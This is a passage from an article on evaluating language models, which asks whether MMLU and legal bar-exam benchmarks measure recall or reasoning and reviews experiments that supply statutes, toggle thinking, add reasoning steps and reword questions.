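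They chose this division, which MMLU's designers had fixed in advance, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing one to suit their results. They admit that it is imperfect. College biology is a STEM subject that requires a lot of recall, and formal logic counts as non-STEM even though it tests reasoning. MMLU's law questions are also non-STEM, although many of them describe a case for the reader to analyse.

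Their own results give further reasons to doubt the stand-in. The table shows how much a question's difficulty changed, in standard deviations, when a feature rose by one standard deviation and the other eight stayed the same:

| Feature | STEM | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Share of words in names | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Rarity of the vocabulary | 0.05 | −0.01 |

If STEM questions tested reasoning and the others tested recall, depth should matter more in STEM, and rare words and names should matter more elsewhere. None of the three features fits this pattern. After the strictest corrections, only the effect of the share of names differed clearly between the two groups, and the difference was the opposite of the prediction. Paquin and Jain suggest a plausible explanation but did not test it. A name in a science question may add a condition to keep track of, while a name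 in a history question may help a model remember the answer.

The practical cost they report is that choosing the 50 best models by total score gives the wrong choice for 22% of the places if the buyer really wants the 50 best on STEM. Eleven models would have to be replaced. Some replacements are inevitable with any smaller set of questions, so they repeated the exercise with random sets:

| Questions used to re-rank the models | Share of the top 50 replaced |
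|---|---|
| The 19 STEM subjects | 22% |
| The same number of questions, picked at random | 14.4% |
| 19 whole subjects, picked at random | 22.4% |

Judging models on random questions led to fewer replacements than judging them on the STEM questions, but the difference could be due to chance. Using random groups of 19 subjects led to just as many replacements as using the STEM questions. The 22% is therefore what we would expect from judging models on any 19 subjects, whatever they require. Paquin and Jain accept that the figure is not independent evidence of two abilities, but their abstract reports it without these comparisons.

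A different test compared model rankings based on parts of MMLU with the overall ranking, giving extra weight to the top places. The STEM ranking agreed with the overall ranking less well than the rankings from 194 of 200 random sets of non-STEM questions of the same size. By this measure, the total score does follow the non-STEM subjects a little more closely, but this can't show that those subjects test recall.

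### Guessing and sensitivity to depth

Paquin and Jain also examined whether performance drops more for stronger models than for weaker ones as questions get deeper. For each model, they calculated the slope of its log-odds of a right answer against depth on the STEM questions. The correlation between this slope and the model's ability was −0.77, which seems to mean that stronger models are much more sensitive to depth.

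Guessing can produce such a correlation by itself. MMLU questions have four options, so a weak model that gets 27% of the shallow questions right can hardly do worse on the deep ones. A strong model has room to fall from 90% to 70%. To see how much this mattered, Paquin and Jain simulated answers from a three-parameter IRT model with a 25% guessing floor and no real link between ability and sensitivity to depth. They then analysed the simulated answers in the same way as the real ones:

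| Models included | Correlation, real answers | Correlation, simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.90 |
| Without the weakest quarter | −0.51 | −0.36 |
| Without the weakest half | −0.40 | −0.12 |

Across all the models, the simulation produced a stronger correlation than the real data, although it contained no real effect. Leaving out the weak models shrinks this artefact, and part of the correlation in the real data then remains.

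They therefore estimated the effect inside the response model, which allows for guessing directly:

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = a(θ − b) + (γ₀ + γ₁θ)W

As before, θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its discrimination. W is the question's depth in standard deviations from the average. γ₀ is the effect of depth on a model of average ability, estimated at −0.300, and γ₁ is the change in that effect for each extra unit of ability, estimated at −0.086. On a question in the middle of the range, one standard deviation of extra depth would lower an average model's accuracy by about 5.6 percentage points and that of a model one unit more able by about 7.2.

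The remaining difference is less than two points, and it doesn't support the view that difficult questions test reasoning. A negative γ₁ means that a strong model's advantage over a weak one gets slightly smaller as depth increases. People who expect deep questions to separate good reasoners from bad ones would predict the opposite. Because every question already has its own discrimination, a negative γ₁ is also mathematically the same as deeper questions having slightly lower discrimination, for whatever reason. The weaknesses of the depth measure also affect this result.

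### Models that know more usually reason better too

Paquin and Jain tested whether STEM and non-STEM questions measure different abilities by estimating a separate ability for each model on each group of questions. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.965. A simpler method, which compared scores on equal-sized sets of STEM and non-STEM questions and corrected for measurement error, gave a correlation of 0.977.

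These figures are reliably below 1, so the two abilities are not identical. The version with two abilities also predicted about 700,000 hidden answers better than the version with one, by much more than chance would explain. But the improvement was tiny. On average, it multiplied the probability assigned to what the language model actually did by only about 1.0003. Because the two abilities are so similar, giving one of them 78% of the weight will seldom change which of two models scores higher, so the claim that MMLU favours models good at retrieval is much weaker than it sounds.

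A high correlation across all models can still hide differences between particular ones. The 1,000 models ranged from about 3 million to over 180 billion parameters, and over such a range larger models usually do better at almost everything. Differences matter more among models of similar overall strength. Qwen2-72B, for example, was 0.88 standard deviations better on STEM than on the other subjects, while the gap for most models was within 0.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were similar overall, so the correlation doesn't rule out a difference in reasoning between them.

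In law, too, models with better recall tend to reason better. *CLaw* (2025) tested how accurately ten models recalled Chinese statutes and how well they analysed 254 cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rating the analyses. The models that recalled more statutes generally got higher ratings. This may be partly because Gemini also assessed the accuracy of the legal knowledge in each analysis.

Doubao-1.5-Pro was an exception. It recalled statutes well but often failed to apply the right ones to a case, and some models that recalled less did better. o1-mini was roughly the opposite, with good reasoning but little legal knowledge. Failures by models like these are informative because the weaker ability is the likely cause. When a model is good at both recall and reasoning, its score on difficult questions can't show which ability produced the right answers, so researchers have to change the question or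 the model to find out.

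## Experiments that separate recall from reasoning

One way to separate recall from reasoning is to sort existing questions by type, as Zhong and colleagues did with China's judicial exam. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) did this on a larger scale, using a program to sort the questions in 11 medical benchmarks. It found that only 32.8% needed complex reasoning, and that models consistently did worse on those than on the rest.

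The program agreed with experts on 81% of the labels. If a fifth of the questions in each group belonged in the other, a real gap of 10 points would look like a gap of 6. Even with perfect labels, part of the gap could have other causes, because reasoning questions may also be longer, cover other topics and depend on rarer facts.

An experiment can keep the question the same and change one thing. Suppose a model gets a question about a bonded warehouse wrong, then gets it right when the evaluator adds the customs regulation to the prompt. The topic and the answer options can't explain the improvement, because they didn't change.

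Training a model on new material can easily change how it formats answers as well as what it knows. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Bangladeshi law and tested them on the country's bar exams. One model's score rose by 50 points when only replies in an exact format counted. It rose by only 3 points when the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, so the training had mostly taught it how to format its answers.

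### Supplying the rule

Supplying a rule should help a model that lacks it, but should change little if the model can already recall the rule and fails to apply it. Mahadi and colleagues tested this with 150 new questions on six Bangladeshi statutes. GPT-5.6 Luna drafted the questions, and two legally trained reviewers later confirmed every answer.

Each question had three versions. The first included no law. The second included the section that settles the question and four other sections of the same statute. The third replaced the section that settles the question with a fifth irrelevant one. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose correctly in all four orderings of the options, which random guessing would achieve on 0.4% of questions.

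| Model | No law | With the right section | Without the right section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39% | 57% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 68% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57% | 77% | 64% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77% | 94% | 79% |

Five of the six models gained 15 to 19 points when given the law. But Qwen3.5-0.8B gained 11 points even without the right section, so over half of its improvement came from something else, perhaps the related vocabulary. The difference between the last two columns better measures what the rule itself added, which was 8 to 15 points for these five models. Llama-3.2-1B gained nothing, probably because it couldn't use the text, so a model that doesn't improve may still not know the rule.

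Results for larger models on harder tasks are less regular. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts graded essays that models wrote with and without the relevant statutes. The statutes raised Claude 3 Opus's average from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100, but raised OpenAI's o3's only from 29.4 to 30.5. Each average covers 21 essays, so o3's gain could easily be chance. Still, missing statutes can't be the main reason for o3's low score.

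Citation rules are a useful test because they are explicit and leave little to interpret. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) tested six models on formatting 914 citations according to the Bluebook, the standard American manual. Without the manual, the models got between 23% and 51% exactly right. Supplying the rules raised accuracy to only 63%. When a model only identified the parts of each citation and an ordinary program applied the rules, accuracy reached 85.5%. Part of the models' difficulty was therefore applying many small rules, even when the rules were supplied.

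Supplying a rule is an imperfect test of knowledge because it also reveals which rule matters, and finding the relevant rule is often part of legal reasoning. Mahadi and colleagues added four irrelevant sections, which leaves the model some, but not all, of the work of finding the rule. *GPBam*, the German benchmark, also measures recall directly by asking models to write out 200 statutory provisions from their citations alone.

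A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the relevant rule. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) reports that between 33% and 63% of four models' responses to civil law questions were correct but did not cite the provision in the answer key. The models may have used the provision without naming it, or found the answer some other way.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can either answer immediately or write out their reasoning first, which is often called thinking. An evaluator could ask such a model the inheritance question both ways. The model has the same knowledge each time, so an improvement with thinking suggests that the question needs steps the model can't carry out when it answers immediately.

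The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) suits this experiment because it requires no legal knowledge. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 of its questions to two models with thinking off and on:

| Model | Logical reasoning (633 questions) | Reading comprehension (404 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3% to 99.1% | 95.8% to 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.0% to 97.9% | 97.5% to 97.8% |

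Ku concludes that thinking helps logical inference more than comprehension. The difference between the two gains is about three standard errors for Claude, so it is probably real, but less than one standard error for GPT-5. Both models also scored so close to 100% that they had little room to improve.

An experiment with legal questions left more room for improvement and had a better control. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports that telling a Claude Sonnet model to reason in writing raised its accuracy on 400 questions from 73.8% to 80.5%. When the model saw only the answer options, the same instruction raised accuracy from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be chance. The benefit seems to have come from working on the question, not from finding clues in the options. With its own thinking setting turned on, the model had written only 59 of the 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) allowed.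 Evaluators should check how much a model wrote before concluding that reasoning didn't help.

Unfortunately, thinking also improves recall. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on factual questions, most of which needed only one fact. All three did better with thinking on, and the gain was no larger on questions labelled complex than on simple ones.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra text seems to give the model more computation before it answers, even when the text has no useful content. Real reasoning helped more than the filler because the model often wrote down related facts, which helped it retrieve the right one. When the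 researchers supplied a short list of those facts and turned thinking off, most of the benefit remained.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11. Difficult legal questions that depend on obscure rules might therefore gain more from thinking than easy ones do, even if none of them requires several steps of reasoning. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing the two kinds of question.

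Thinking can also make results worse. In *ContractEval* (2025), which asks models to find risky clauses in contracts, most of the models tested with thinking both on and off were less accurate with it on, perhaps because they included irrelevant clauses.

### Adding steps under the same rules

An evaluator can change how much reasoning the question needs instead of changing the model's reasoning. In the inheritance question, each of the two grandsons receives 20,000 reais. If one of them had also died and left two children, each of those children would receive 10,000 reais. To work this out, the candidate has to apply the same rule once more but doesn't need to know any more law.

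Accuracy would probably fall a little on longer chains even if each step were no harder. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, will get three steps right 86% of the time and six steps right 74% of the time. A steeper fall would suggest that the model has trouble keeping track of earlier results.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests current models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on invented logic problems of different depths. Accuracy fell as proofs got longer, but the deeper problems also had more facts and rules. A typical problem had two facts and no rules at depth zero, and nine facts and three rules at depth two. The fall was also steeper when the statement could be proved than when it couldn't. The models tended to answer that no proof existed, which is correct when the statement can't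 be proved, so part of the fall may reflect that tendency.

Legal exceptions can form chains too, where a requirement applies unless an exception does, and the exception applies unless something overrides it. For *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) invented a statute on certifying spacecraft, so no model could have learned its rules in training, and supplied its full text. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 cases correctly. They repeated the seven cases it got wrong ten times each, and it got all 70 attempts wrong.

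On immigration rules with alternative routes but no deeply nested exceptions, the strongest models got all 43 cases right, though the two sets of rules differed in more than their exceptions. The earlier failures had also mostly disappeared by April, when Simpson and colleagues tested a model under the same name and it got only about one of the 68 spacecraft cases wrong. Their company sells a rule-checking program as an alternative to language models, so they have an interest in showing that the models fail, but they reported the improvement themselves.

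A cleaner test would keep the statute and change one fact in the case so that an exception applies. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) makes a related distinction between exceptions that only appear in a statute and those that affect the outcome. A question about a long statute with many exceptions can still be easy if none of them applies.

Many studies of depth compare different cases instead. *HOLogicBench* (2026) measures depth as the largest number of named rules that a case applies in sequence, and explains that its curves do not isolate the effect of depth. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the law into rules. *DeonticBench* (2026) gives models the statutes or policies they need. In four of its five areas of law and policy, the programs that solve the hard cases are 8% to 31% longer than average. Extra steps may explain some of those cases' difficulty, but program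 length is only a rough measure of reasoning depth.

The number of steps is an incomplete measure of difficulty even in arithmetic. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, edited steps in arithmetic problems and checked whether models changed their answers to match. GLM-5.3 did so 7.4 points more often on problems it had originally solved than on all problems. Such a gap would be expected if the solved problems were easier, but differences in the number of operations accounted for only 43% of it, and for as little as 22% with another model.

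### Rewording questions and changing the law

A model may answer an old exam question correctly because it has seen the question and remembers the answer. Caparroz and colleagues suspected that Sabiá-3 had done this on some of the Brazilian exams. To test for this, an evaluator can change the names, reorder the options and rewrite the sentences without changing the law or the answer. If the model then fails, it may have been relying on the original wording.

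Rewording can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen it, so the test needs a comparison. Suppose a model's score falls from 84% to 74% when an evaluator rewords an old exam, and from 70% to 66% when the evaluator rewords a newly written one in the same way. The extra fall of 6 points on the old exam is a better estimate of the effect of memory than the full 10. An evaluator could also compare Sabiá-3's fall with that of models less likely to have trained on Brazilian exams. A model that has learned a question's content thoroughly may still answer it correctly after rewording, so a small fall doesn't prove that the exam was new to it.

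An easier check is to use an exam that took place after the model's training. Ku compared the older LSAT questions with an exam from April 2025, which none of the models could have seen. The six large models scored between 2.8 points lower and 2.5 points higher on the older questions than on the new exam. The new exam had only 77 questions, so the comparison could have missed a small effect of memory. But GPT-5 got 76 of them right, so it could do well without having memorised the test.

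A stricter test changes a rule or a fact so that the answer changes too. For example, an evaluator could tell the model to assume that grandchildren take only half of a dead parent's share. The remembered answer is then wrong, so the model has to work through the new rule to get the question right.

However, a model that can reason and has never seen the exam may fail because it defaults to the real law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) describes a natural version of this problem, in which the law that preceded a new civil code still governs older cases. Models given a single provision correctly identified whether it came from the code or the earlier law 88% to 100% of the time, but they did far worse at choosing the right version for an old case. Missing knowledge and a memorised answer key are therefore both unlikely explanations.

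### More answer options

*LEXam*, the benchmark of 340 Swiss law exams, includes an experiment that makes questions harder without changing the law in them. It uses 385 questions, each with five legal statements to judge. The options are combinations of statements, such as "only i and iv". The researchers kept the question and the statements and offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations:

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
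|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 52% | 45% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61% | 49% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 36% | 29% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 42% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 44% | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 36% | 23% | 22% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 34% | 24% | 17% |

Gemini and Claude stayed first and second throughout, but DeepSeek-V3 fell from third to last. It had been almost level with the next two models, so its third place meant little. But it went from 5 points ahead of GPT-4o to 6 points behind on the same statements.

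Five statements allow 32 combinations, so the longest version lists them all and the model has to judge every statement correctly. With four options, it can often rule out the wrong ones after judging only two or three statements, and blind guessing also succeeds more often.

Partial knowledge can explain nearly all of Gemini's decline as the number of options grows. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 81.3% of the time, with independent mistakes, and picks the option that best matches its judgements. With the same legal ability throughout, its expected accuracy is 71% with four options, 56% with eight, 44% with 16 and 36% with 32. These figures are close to Gemini's actual scores. Partial knowledge is also a simpler explanation than the one in *LEXam*, which attributes the decline to guessing and misleading cues.

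The same calculation works less well for DeepSeek-V3. Its score with 32 options implies about 52% with four, well below the 59% it got. The long list may have exposed a weakness outside legal reasoning, such as losing track of the combinations.

*LEXam* also has 2,841 open questions with reference answers and guidance on the expected approach, such as spotting the issue, recalling the rule or applying it. In one, three people sign a contract that allows arbitration in Switzerland, and the candidate has to decide whether a Swiss statute on international cases applies to a dispute between two of them. The candidate must find the right article, check whether the parties chose a valid place of arbitration, and notice that both parties to the dispute live in Switzerland. A model that cited the wrong article and missed where the two live received 0.2 out of 1.

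Readers can't tell from that score how much each mistake lowered it. The guidance would allow separate marks for the issue, the rule and its application, but *LEXam* reports one score per model. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separate marking. Its 96 invented scenarios each involve five rules, and it measures which of the relevant rules a model finds, whether the model applies them correctly, and how good the answer is. Models often failed at both finding and applying the rules.

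### A design that combines the experiments

Supplying the rule in the prompt and turning on reasoning are most informative when combined, because reasoning can help a model recall a rule as well as apply it. If the prompt contains the rule, better recall of that rule can't explain an improvement from reasoning.

Suppose an evaluator chooses 100 easy and 100 difficult legal questions, labelled using other models' results. The model under test answers each question four times: without help, with the rule, with reasoning on, and with both. Together with the two difficulty groups, this gives eight scores. The table shows some invented patterns for the difficult questions:

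| What holds the model back | No help | Rule only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never learned the rules | 40% | 80% | 42% | 82% |
| It can't do the steps at once | 40% | 42% | 80% | 82% |
| It lacks the rules and can't do the steps at once | 40% | 45% | 45% | 80% |
| It learned the rules but struggles to recall them | 40% | 80% | 70% | 82% |
| Something else, such as wrong answer keys | 40% | 42% | 42% | 44% |

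Turning reasoning on improves the score of a model that struggles to recall rules by 30 points, but adds only 2 points once the model has the rule. The number of steps was therefore not the main difficulty, although someone who ran only the first part of the experiment would probably conclude that the questions needed many steps.

Comparing the gains on easy and difficult questions shows what the difficulty label measures. If supplying the rule adds 40 points on difficult questions and 5 on easy ones, the label mostly separates questions that need rare rules from those that need common ones. If reasoning adds much more on the difficult questions even when the model has the rule, the label reflects how much reasoning a question needs, at least for that model. Accuracy can't rise much on easy questions that the model nearly always gets right, so the evaluator should compare odds as well as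 percentages.

The same design can help explain one model's lead over another. Suppose model A leads model B by 15 points on difficult questions. If the lead shrinks to 3 points when both models are given the rules, better knowledge probably explains most of it. If the lead stays at 15 points when both are given the rules and grows when reasoning is turned on, model A is probably better at applying rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had no reasoning setting, but an evaluator could have told them either to give only a letter or to write out their reasoning first.

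*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) reports a similar experiment outside law. Thinking raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 9.9 points when the model had no extra information, by 7 to 8 points with helpful information, and by only 2 to 3 points with misleading information. Helpful information therefore replaced only a small part of what thinking added. But it was not always the exact fact the model lacked, so recall may still account for some of the remaining gain.

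Two controls would make the design more reliable. Supplying irrelevant sections of the same statute would show whether any legal text improves accuracy, and replacing the reasoning with filler would show whether extra computation is enough to improve it. The evaluator would also need to check that the supplied rule doesn't repeat the wording of the right option.

For one model, 100 difficult questions would be enough to detect a large effect. For the model that struggles to recall rules, supplying the rule reduces the benefit of reasoning by 28 points, with a standard error of roughly 6 to 9 points. When comparing two models, the standard error grows to between 9 and 12 points, so their reductions would have to differ by about 17 to 24 points to be statistically significant. The questions must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 scored so close to full marks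 on the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exam that supplying rules or allowing reasoning would add almost nothing.
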